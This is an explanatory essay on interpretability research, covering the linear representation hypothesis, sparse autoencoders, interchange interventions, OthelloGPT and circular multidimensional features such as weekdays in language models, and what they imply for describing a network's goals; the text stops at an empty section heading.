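# Multidimensional and nonlinear features in neural networks, and what they imply for stating a network's goals

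## Features, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network represents properties of its input as directions in the space of activations, and that the contributions of different properties add up. Many of the field's best results depend on this hypothesis. Since 2024, researchers have also published cases that do not fit it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

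The dispute over whether all features are directions matters for a practical problem in AI safety. Training gives a network dispositions that nobody wrote down. One way to state them would be to write the network's goal as more of some quantities it represents and less of others, which requires knowing what those quantities are. If they are all directions, the goal is a function of a list of numbers that simple arithmetic can extract. If some are not, that function will omit or misdescribe them.

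### Finding a direction and testing it

At one position in a text, the activations of a layer with $d$ neurons form a point in a $d$-dimensional vector space called the activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, written as a function from inputs to one or more numbers. For example, the sentiment of a film review, from hostile to warm, is a feature with one number. A direction is a vector in activation space, and projecting the activations onto it gives one number. Where the linear representation hypothesis holds, a feature has a direction for which this number tracks the feature's value.

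In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They fed the models template reviews with positive or negative adjectives, recorded the activations at those words, and used several methods to find candidate directions. The simplest method subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. Another trains a linear probe, a classifier that separates the two groups by a weighted sum of the activations, and takes the weights as the direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and returns the direction along which the activations vary most. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions from the probe and the difference of averages had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular).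 Every pair of methods scored at least 0.73, and a random direction scored at most 0.02 against any of them.

A probe can show that information is present, but to show that the network uses it, researchers need to intervene by overwriting part of an activation during a run and watching the output. Tigges and colleagues paired phrases of opposite sentiment from a standard set of film reviews. In one layer of a Pythia model, they replaced only the component along the sentiment direction with its value from the opposite phrase. Using a direction trained to produce this effect flipped the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5% of pairs. The flip rate was 12 to 17% for the directions from PCA, the probe and the averages, and under 1% for a random direction. So methods that find nearly the same direction for a feature can differ threefold in how well their directions control it. Replacing two or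 three dimensions instead of one lowered the flip rate to 49% and 39% respectively. This supports a single direction, though the extra dimensions may have overfitted because there were so few training examples.

Steering is a looser kind of intervention that moves an activation along a chosen path, most often by adding a multiple of a direction. Adding negative multiples of the sentiment direction made the continuation of an enthusiastic review steadily more hostile while the text stayed coherent. Steering also works in much larger models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had the model choose between pairs of activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of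 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Although stated preferences are not goals, they are similar enough to show why directions look like promising units for describing a network's goals.

Sentiment shares its space with a great many other features. Models appear to store more of them than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. The usual tool for pulling them apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that rebuilds each activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe, training minimises

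$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors, $z$ lists how strongly each one is active, and the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry of the dictionary is one direction, so the method has the hypothesis built in. One SAE with 13 million features had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model it came from could also answer questions about small coffee shops there. From such gaps Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), guessed that the true number of features was at least a hundred times larger.

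### Swapping a variable between two runs

Replacing one component tests only one number, so researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm with its own intermediate variables. They pick a variable in the hypothesised algorithm and a place in the network that might hold it. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the values at that place from the source run into the base run, and compare the new output with the algorithm's output after the same swap is made to its variable. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

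A variable can be hard to locate in a network because it need not have neurons of its own. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "A and B" from two bits. Its hidden layer only rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" when the two hidden activations sum to more than 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), copying the first bit from source to base should make the answer true. The hidden activations are about (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the first neuron's activation gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the answer stays false. The copy fails because that neuron holds a mixture of both bits. Undoing the rotation first turns the activations back into (0, 1) and (1,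 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and after the rotation is reapplied the sum is 1.88 and the answer is true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation when nobody knows it in advance. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the base and source activations, the patched activation is

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - \Pi) R h_b + \Pi R h_s\big],$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $\Pi$ selects a subspace whose dimension the researcher fixes beforehand. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, and only $R$, until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. In current practice, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, the IIA comes from new swaps that played no part in the search.

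Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found subspaces for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an IIA of 1.00, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a subspace with a perfect IIA for the variable "this word implies that word". But a further rotation split it into two parts that encoded only the identities of the two words. The perfect IIA showed that swapping the subspace had the right effects, but it didn't show that the network had computed the relation there. They could also raise the IIA on untrained networks once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, so a high IIA is weaker evidence the larger the space DAS searches. Allowing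 nonlinear maps, as the definition of DAS already does, makes this problem worse.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

Anthropic's researchers originally wrote the hypothesis as an equation: when features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_{f_1}, x_{f_2}, \dots$, the activation is

$$x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots,$$

with one direction $W_f$ for each feature. In July 2024, prompted by work on multidimensional features, Olah pointed out that this runs together two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematician's sense: several features present at once add up, and a feature that is present more strongly contributes a longer vector of the same kind.

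Olah argued that mathematical linearity, meaning that features' contributions add, matters far more than whether each feature is one-dimensional. Most existing methods would need little change if some features required a plane or a larger subspace, but if contributions did not add, even basic questions, such as how to read a network's weights, would be open again. He described a multidimensional feature as a set of rays from the origin, where distance along a ray represents intensity and the ray's angle represents meaning. Each ray works like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, which is why a probe for one chosen property can succeed even when the underlying feature has several dimensions. He offered all this as a working definition and expected it to change.

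The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how many features it covers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. One good counterexample would refute the strong form, but no counterexample can refute the weak form, because it allows for features that aren't directions. Barez and colleagues, in a late 2026 survey of the evidence, call the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings". That description is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify the settings.

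### Writing a feature in and reading it out

Olah wondered whether a definition of linearity should also require that a linear function can recover each feature's value, and left the matter undecided. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this is a separate and stronger requirement. Let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the values of $m$ features on some input. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors weighted by these values, $\sum_i z_i a_i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activation is within a small error $\epsilon$ of $z_i$.

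The vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$ need not be the same. Garg and colleagues use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "cat" contributes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −1) recovers the "cat" feature exactly, because its inner product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. The probe (0, 1) does the same for "happy". The overlap between each feature's probe and the other features' representation vectors has to be small.

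Reading many features linearly takes many dimensions. Suppose at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active at once. An unrestricted decoder can recover them all from about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, but with linear probes the number has to grow roughly as $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes, up to a factor that depends on $\epsilon$, and that one cannot do much better. Each probe picks up a little interference from every other active feature. Keeping each overlap below $\epsilon/k$ keeps the total below $\epsilon$, and random directions overlap that little only once the dimension reaches about $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions that linear probes need, but only about doubles the number that an unrestricted decoder needs.

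A network could thus write all its features in linearly and still hold some that no linear probe recovers. A linear probe can also recover a feature that is not written in linearly. In an activation of the form $(z, z^2)$, the probe can read $z$ from the first coordinate, yet the activation is not a multiple of any fixed vector. This matters for stating goals because steering a feature requires $a_i$ and measuring it requires $b_i$, and Garg and colleagues construct cases where these are almost perpendicular. Requiring both vectors to have a length close to 1 rules out such cases, because they must then point in nearly the same direction.

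### Features that are not single directions

A feature may occupy a flat subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction. A city's location is a plausible example. Lee and colleagues list latitude and longitude among the features that linear methods have recovered from language models, and together the two span a plane. This causes little difficulty, because each coordinate has its own direction and a formula can use both.

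A curved set inside such a subspace is harder to handle. In the weekday circle, the seven days sit in calendar order around a circle in a plane. Linear functions can still read the two coordinates, but most pairs of coordinates don't correspond to any day. For example, the average of two days on opposite sides falls near the centre of the circle. Moving steadily in any one direction also leaves the circle. This curvature is compatible with Olah's mathematical linearity, since every point on the circle can be the end of a ray.

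Coding by magnitude does not fit Olah's definition, which reserves a vector's length for the intensity of a feature. In the onion representations of some recurrent networks, the same token vectors recur at different lengths, and the length encodes the token's position in a sequence. Even a complete list of directions does not contain that information.

### The Othello network

Before concluding that a network represents a feature nonlinearly, researchers have to be sure they have identified the right feature. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a small eight-layer language model trained on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The model received only lists of moves, with no description of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations*, the paper that introduced it, reported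 that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for each square from black, white or empty to whether it held a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent, or nothing.

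| Probe | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
| Linear, black / white / empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear, black / white / empty | 63–99% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 91–99.6% |

The linear colour probe had learned almost nothing from the first layer, since always guessing the most likely colour for each square scores 62%. The gap comes from the rules of the game. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes, deciding whether a move is legal requires only distinguishing one's own discs from the opponent's. Colour also depends on whose turn it is, since a disc of the player to move is black on odd turns and white on even ones. Even if a network stores both facts as directions, no weighted sum of the two gives the colour, because the colour depends on their product.

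Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network used these directions. Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations to flip one disc left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, against 2.72 with no intervention and 0.12 for the earlier, more laborious nonlinear edits. From about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, which suggests that it also uses a simpler rule, one that doesn't need the full board, as the board fills up. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions in those late positions.

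### What a claim of linearity has to specify

The same network can therefore count as evidence for or against linearity, depending on the variable. Lee and colleagues generalize this point. They count 447 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and many of these papers rely on results about other features in other layers. The mathematical arguments for linearity mostly concern a model's final layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Even within a single layer, linearity depends on the relation. In two language models, a linear map captured relations that are frequent in the training data, such as country and capital, but not rare ones, such as company and chief executive.

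They propose that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model $M$, layer $l$, feature $f$ and distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. The feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the layer's activation predicts its value on inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ with an average error below a stated tolerance. The further claim that the network uses this representation requires an intervention that changes the output as a change in the feature should. The probing part of this definition concerns what Garg and colleagues call accessibility, and does not establish whether the network encodes the feature as a fixed vector.

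$\mathcal{D}$ is the awkward item on that list for a statement of goals. A probe's accuracy is measured on chosen test inputs, but people want to know a network's goals mainly to predict its behavior in situations that nobody has tested.

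## When a feature cannot be split into separate directions

One could describe the weekday circle as two one-dimensional features, one for each axis of its plane, that are always active together, and the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis would still hold. Olah raised this worry in the same 2024 note for Anthropic that separated one-dimensionality from additivity. He thought it plausible that any multidimensional feature is a collection of one-dimensional ones, so there must be a further reason to call it a single feature. He suggested checking whether intermediate values, such as midnight on Tuesday, fall between their neighbours, and whether some choice of axes is more natural than the others.

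In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) use a statistical definition: a feature is multidimensional if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The 2024 version of the paper, titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, started a discussion, which included Olah's note, about whether "nonlinear" and "multidimensional" mean the same thing. Engels, Michaud and colleagues agreed that they don't. Each of their features is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and they had called it nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They changed the title to show that they dispute only the claim that every feature is a single direction, and not the claim that contributions add up.

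### Independent parts and parts that never co-occur

In this framework, a $d_f$-dimensional feature is a function $\mathbf{f}$ that maps some subset of the possible inputs to points in $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$. The feature is active on that subset. Running a body of text through the network produces a cloud of such points, with some probability distribution $p$. To try to split the feature, one rotates and shifts the cloud and then divides the coordinates into two groups, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

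$$R\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c} = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{a}\\ \mathbf{b}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $R$ is an orthonormal matrix and $\mathbf{c}$ a constant. The feature is reducible if some $R$ and $\mathbf{c}$ make the distribution either separable,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}),$$

or a mixture,

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,q(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,r(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}), \qquad 0<w<1.$$

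Here $\delta(\mathbf{b})$ puts all its mass at $\mathbf{b}=0$, and the distributions $q\delta$ and $r$ must not overlap. In a separable feature, knowing $\mathbf{a}$ gives no information about $\mathbf{b}$. In a mixture, a share $w$ of the points has $\mathbf{b}=0$ and so lies on a lower-dimensional set. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. Every place has both, but they describe different things. Their example of a mixture is a dog's breed in a one-hot code, which gives each breed its own coordinate. The Labrador coordinate $\mathbf{b}$, for instance, is 1 for Labradors and 0 for all other dogs.

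The separability condition has a longer history in statistics. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. The paper shows that a vector divides into irreducible parts in essentially one way if its covariance exists and no independent part is Gaussian. Gaussians are an exception because two independent ones of equal variance stay independent under every rotation, so their distribution doesn't determine a unique pair of axes.

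Theis allowed any invertible matrix, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations, and this difference can change whether a feature counts as irreducible. For example, the "cat" and "happy" features from the previous section contribute along (1, 0) and (1, 1). If their strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the activations fill a slanted parallelogram. An invertible matrix can straighten it into a square with independent sides, but no rotation can, and no line contains a positive share of the points. The cloud therefore counts as irreducible under the rotation-only test, although two independent features produced it. The test gives the right answer only if separate features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, as the usual picture of superposition assumes.

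### Four seasons and seven days

Suppose a network represented the four seasons as evenly spaced points on a circle, and all four were equally common. If the points are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the two coordinates are dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. Rotating the points by 45 degrees moves them to $(\pm 1/\sqrt{2}, \pm 1/\sqrt{2})$. One sign now distinguishes spring and summer from autumn and winter, and the other distinguishes summer and autumn from winter and spring. Every combination of signs is equally likely, so neither sign gives any information about the other. This circle of seasons is therefore reducible to two independent yes-or-no features.

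No rotation can separate seven days arranged on a circle into two independent coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, every value of one could occur with every value of the other, so the possible points would form a rectangular grid. Seven is prime, so a grid of seven points must be a single row, and seven points on a circle don't lie in a straight line.

The difference matters when editing the feature, or stating a goal over it, one direction at a time. In the rotated square, replacing one coordinate of a season with its value from another season always gives a season. In the heptagon, replacing one coordinate of a day with its value from another day gives a point that is not a day, unless the two days are mirror images across a coordinate axis. A formula that rewards the two coordinates separately is therefore easy to interpret for the seasons but not for the days.

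### A loophole in the mixture condition

If the mixture condition is read strictly, this result does not hold. The plane can be rotated and shifted so that a line through two corners of the heptagon becomes $\mathbf{b}=0$. Two sevenths of the mass then lie on a lower-dimensional set and the other five points lie off it, so the equation for a mixture holds with $w = 2/7$. The same argument works for any finite set of points that doesn't fit on one line, because some line always passes through some of the points and misses the rest. On this reading, every finite feature is reducible, including the paper's main example.

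The paper's prose definition of a mixture is stricter than its equation. It describes a mixture as two features that "cannot be active at the same time", so $\mathbf{a}$ would have to be zero whenever $\mathbf{b}$ is nonzero. All the points would then lie on two perpendicular lines. Two lines cross a circle at no more than four points, so the heptagon would not be a mixture, while the dog breeds still would be. The square would also still be a mixture, because its corners in the original position lie on the two axes.

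Real data also rarely meets the conditions exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent. The parallel at 45 degrees south crosses land only in southern South America and New Zealand, so a town's latitude can rule out most longitudes. Engels and colleagues therefore replace both conditions with measures of how closely a feature meets each one.

### Two graded measures

The separability index is the least mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

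$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min_R I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}), \qquad I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}} p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) \log_2 \frac{p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})}{p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})}.$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when the two parts are independent. A high separability index means, despite the name, that the feature is hard to separate.

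The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that one thin band can catch:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ \Pr\!\left(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2\big]}\right).$$

In a plane, $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$ define a line. The band around it extends on each side by $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. A high index suggests a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's online commentary, gives the example of a supposed two-dimensional feature that uses one axis on 60% of tokens and the other axis on the remaining 40%. A band along the first axis contains 60% of the points, so the index is about 0.60.

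For the heptagon, take one axis through a corner and the centre. The other six corners form three mirror-image pairs across this axis, so the coordinate along it has four possible values, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The perpendicular coordinate has seven different values and identifies the day by itself. It therefore reveals everything about the coordinate along the axis, and the mutual information equals that coordinate's entropy:

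$$\tfrac{1}{7}\log_2 7 + 3\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}\log_2\tfrac{7}{2} \approx 1.95 \text{ bits}.$$

The mutual information is 1.95 bits whenever either axis lines up with one of the heptagon's seven lines of symmetry. At every other angle, each coordinate alone identifies the day, and the mutual information is $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. The separability index is the minimum over all angles, so it is 1.95 bits. Since a line meets a circle at no more than two points, the best thin band contains two of the seven days.

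The table sets these values beside those for other ideal distributions and for the weekday points that Engels and colleagues extracted from GPT-2.

| Distribution | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index, $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely points in a square | 0 | 0.50 |
| Seven equally likely one-hot points | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Seven equally likely points in a heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 |
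| Uniform continuous circle | infinite | 0.22 |
| Weekday points in GPT-2, measured | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The graded index closes the loophole by measuring the share of points that fall inside a band. A one-hot code for seven breeds and a heptagon of seven days are both finite sets, and both meet the strict equation for a mixture. However, one band can contain six of the breeds, but no band contains more than two of the days. As the number of points grows, the share approaches 1 for a one-hot code, while for evenly spaced points on a circle it approaches 0.22, the value for a continuous circle. The loophole reappears if $\epsilon$ shrinks, because the index of a continuous circle falls to zero while that of an exact heptagon stays at 2/7 however narrow the band. This agrees with the paper's remark that filling in the space between the days, which its definition does not require, would make the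 feature look less like a mixture.

The measured weekday points look considerably easier to split than an ideal heptagon. One likely reason is that each day has many points instead of one. Engels and colleagues found that these activations vary mainly in intensity, which appears in the plane as distance from the centre, so they describe the overall shape as a cone. Points for one day therefore spread along a ray, and a band that follows the ray can catch many of them. Days also differ in how often they occur in text, which changes both indices.

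### Choices that the indices leave open

No threshold on either index separates reducible from irreducible features. Engels and colleagues describe the degree of reducibility their measures return as "possibly subjective". They judge the weekday points by comparing them with other groups of activations in GPT-2. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most of those groups have a separability index below 0.2 bits and a mixture index above 0.4. Compared with those groups, the weekday points stand out clearly on separability but much less on the mixture index, where their 0.475 is at the low end of the ordinary range.

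The two indices can also disagree. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, the best band contained only 8% of the points, so the feature was unlikely to be a mixture, but its mutual information fell below 0.5 bits at the best angle, so it was probably separable. Any ranking therefore has to combine the two indices. Multiplying $S$ by $1-M_\epsilon$ placed the group of activations for the months 28th out of 1,000. Ranking each group by the worse of its positions on the two indices moved the months down to 105th, but moved the days only from 9th to 8th.

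The numbers also depend on how they are estimated. To estimate mutual information in a plane, the authors rescale the cloud, divide it into a 40 by 40 grid, and try 1,000 angles. On a perfect continuous circle the true value is infinite, because each coordinate exactly determines the magnitude of the other, so any finite estimate reflects the size of the grid cells. For the mixture index, they search for the best band by gradient descent, which can miss it and make a feature look more irreducible than it is.

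For features with more than two dimensions, they apply both tests to pairs of neighbouring principal components and average the results. This shortcut can miss structure that is visible only in the full space. A one-hot code for seven days is clearly a mixture in its full space, but its seven points project onto a regular heptagon in a suitably chosen plane, where they get exactly the same scores as a true weekday circle.

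### Superposition with planes

With irreducible features in hand, Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis. The one-dimensional version holds that the activation on input $t$ is

$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\, f_i(t),$$

where the features $f_i$ are sparse (each one is inactive on most inputs) and far outnumber the $d$ dimensions of the space. The vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ are nearly perpendicular. The multidimensional version holds that

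$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \sum_i V_i\, \mathbf{f}_i(t),$$

where each $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a sparse, irreducible feature of low dimension $d_{f_i}$ and $V_i$ is a $d \times d_{f_i}$ matrix that places it in the activation space. The subspaces of different features must be nearly perpendicular: no unit vector from one may have an inner product larger than a small $\delta$, in absolute value, with a unit vector from another. The 2024 version also required the features to be independent of one another wherever they are active together. The published statement of the hypothesis drops that condition.

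The multidimensional hypothesis is the stricter of the two. Any plane can be described by a pair of perpendicular directions, and the one-dimensional version doesn't limit how strongly its features may depend on one another, so an activation that fits the multidimensional version also fits the one-dimensional version. The weekday circle therefore fits the one-dimensional equation, but it contradicts the assumption that each term in the equation is a meaningful unit by itself. A goal written over separate directions relies on that assumption, because the equation alone would hold equally well for any pair of perpendicular axes in the weekday plane.

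Planes take up more room than single directions, though the space can still hold a great many. A theorem in the 2024 version guarantees room for at least

$$\frac{1}{k}\,e^{C\delta^2 d/k^2}$$

nearly perpendicular subspaces of up to $k$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. The proof starts with a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors and bundles them $k$ at a time. Small overlaps between vectors can add up across two bundles, so the original vectors have to be closer to perpendicular than the bundles need to be. The guaranteed number still grows exponentially with $d$, but because of the $k^2$ in the exponent, planes need about four times as many dimensions as single directions for the same rate of growth.

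In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Mendel argued that the striking fact about the weekday circle is that the days are in order. The superposition hypothesis attributes overlaps between vectors to crowding, and on that account it doesn't matter which vectors end up as neighbours. One reader objected that the overlaps between all pairs of vectors determine the arrangement, apart from a rotation. They do, but a complete table of overlaps records the order of the days without explaining it.

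The multidimensional version lets related values share a plane, but it doesn't predict their order either. Seven equally likely days can go around a heptagon in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and every order gets the same score on both indices. A one-hot code contains all 360 orders, each in a different plane, and the planes all carry equal variation. So evidence that a network represents the week as a cycle has to show the days in calendar order, in a plane that carries more variation than the planes for other orders.

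### Statistical dependence and use

Both indices describe a cloud of points that depends on the text as well as the network. In the square of seasons, suppose the text mentions spring and autumn four times as often as summer and winter. The four points and the network do not change, but the two signs now agree 80% of the time, and the separability index rises from 0 to about 0.28 bits. A feature can therefore become less reducible just because the researcher chose a different text.

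Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". A network might represent the seven days of the week as a regular heptagon but use it only to tell weekends from weekdays. A single direction would be enough for that, because one straight line separates two neighbouring corners from the other five. The heptagon would still count as irreducible under the indices. Conversely, a network might always use the two independent signs of the season together, and the square would still count as reducible.

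The authors considered a definition based on use. Let $\mathbf{x}_j$ be the activation on prompt $j$, $M$ the rest of the network, and $h$ a function that extracts the answer from the output. A projection $P$ picks out a "representation space" if, for every pair of prompts $j$ and $j'$,

$$h\big(M((I-P)\,\mathbf{x}_j + P\,\mathbf{x}_{j'})\big) = h\big(M(\mathbf{x}_{j'})\big).$$

This is an interchange intervention in which copying only the part of the activation inside the subspace from one prompt to another must always carry over the whole answer. If the smallest subspace that meets this requirement has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional for that task. Engels and colleagues use the statistical definition as their main one because it lets them search ordinary text for features that nobody has thought to test, whereas the intervention definition requires a specific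 set of prompts.

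## Finding multidimensional features in trained language models

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find multidimensional features, even though each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction. They reasoned that an SAE would need several entries to cover one multidimensional feature and that those entries would point in similar directions, so grouping similar entries should recover the feature.

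### From dictionary entries to clouds of points

They searched two language models, GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B, in five steps.

1. Train an SAE on the activations of one layer. For GPT-2 they took an existing SAE for layer 7, with about 25,000 entries. For Mistral they trained their own on over a billion tokens, with 65,536 entries per layer.
2. Group the entries by the cosine similarity of their vectors. For GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, a standard method that divides items into a chosen number of groups, here 1,000. Mistral's dictionary was too large for this, so they linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. Layer 8 gave about 2,700 clusters.
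3. Run activations through the SAE and rebuild each one from the entries of a single cluster, skipping inputs on which none of those entries is active.
4. Project the rebuilt activations onto planes formed by neighbouring principal components.
5. Inspect the planes by eye, or score them with the separability and mixture indices.

The third step removes everything else in the activation. At the word "Tuesday", that might include information about grammar and topic, and variation in these could easily hide a small circle. The method worked almost perfectly on synthetic data. Engels and colleagues placed points on two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 entries on them. Dividing the entries into two clusters recovered both circles. Language models are harder because many features are active at once and nobody knows how many clusters to look for.

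### Why the entries spread around a circle

The strengths in a standard SAE cannot be negative, so two perpendicular vectors can cover only a quarter of their plane. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with two entries on points from one circle, it had to shift the circle by a constant offset and keep both entries active on every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With ten entries, the vectors spread out around the circle and only some of them were active on any one point.

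Geometry explains why the penalty favours more vectors. Take $n$ vectors pointing to evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Reconstructing a point at the tip of one vector takes a strength of 1 from that vector alone. Reconstructing a point midway between two neighbours takes both, and their strengths add up to $1/\cos(180°/n)$. That total is 1.41 for four vectors, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24, so adding vectors lowers the penalty, but by less and less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss levelled off only once the SAEs had dozens of entries.

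Crowding also makes the vectors similar enough to cluster. The cosine similarity of neighbours is 0 for four vectors evenly spaced around a circle, 0.71 for eight and 0.97 for 24. With the cutoff of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, evenly spaced vectors stay in one cluster only if there are at least six.

Covering common features this finely may use up entries that rarer features need. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as dividing $N$ entries among features, where the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $n$ entries reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of features that receive any entry grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so its ratio to $N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows. In one simulation, the loss fell slowly with added entries only for the most common feature, and every other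 feature needed just one entry. The most common feature took up so many entries that an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points' distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped adding ever more vectors and the loss levelled off early. Real features may well vary like this, since the weekday points in GPT-2 differ mainly in intensity. That would make SAEs more efficient but hinder the search, which relies on many vectors crowding together. For example, four vectors at right angles can cover a plane, but clustering by cosine similarity would not group them.

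### What the search found

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters and found three circles: the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In layer 8 of Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again. The Mistral circles also had extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

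They ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the two indices combined, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They had already picked out these three clusters by eye, so the ranking is mainly a check on the indices. They offer no interpretation for most of the other clusters near the top. Two of these, which they label "such" and "B", seem to be arranged partly by which token comes next in the text.

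The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity because the full shape is closer to a cone, so a plot of the first two components can miss the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the weekday circle in the second and third components in Llama 3.1 8B, but they argue that it behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring.

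The search found few other features that were both interpretable and clearly irreducible. Engels and colleagues give four possible reasons. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent, or most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions. The clustering may also be too weak to find some features, or models may contain few multidimensional features.

### How SAEs divide up a curve

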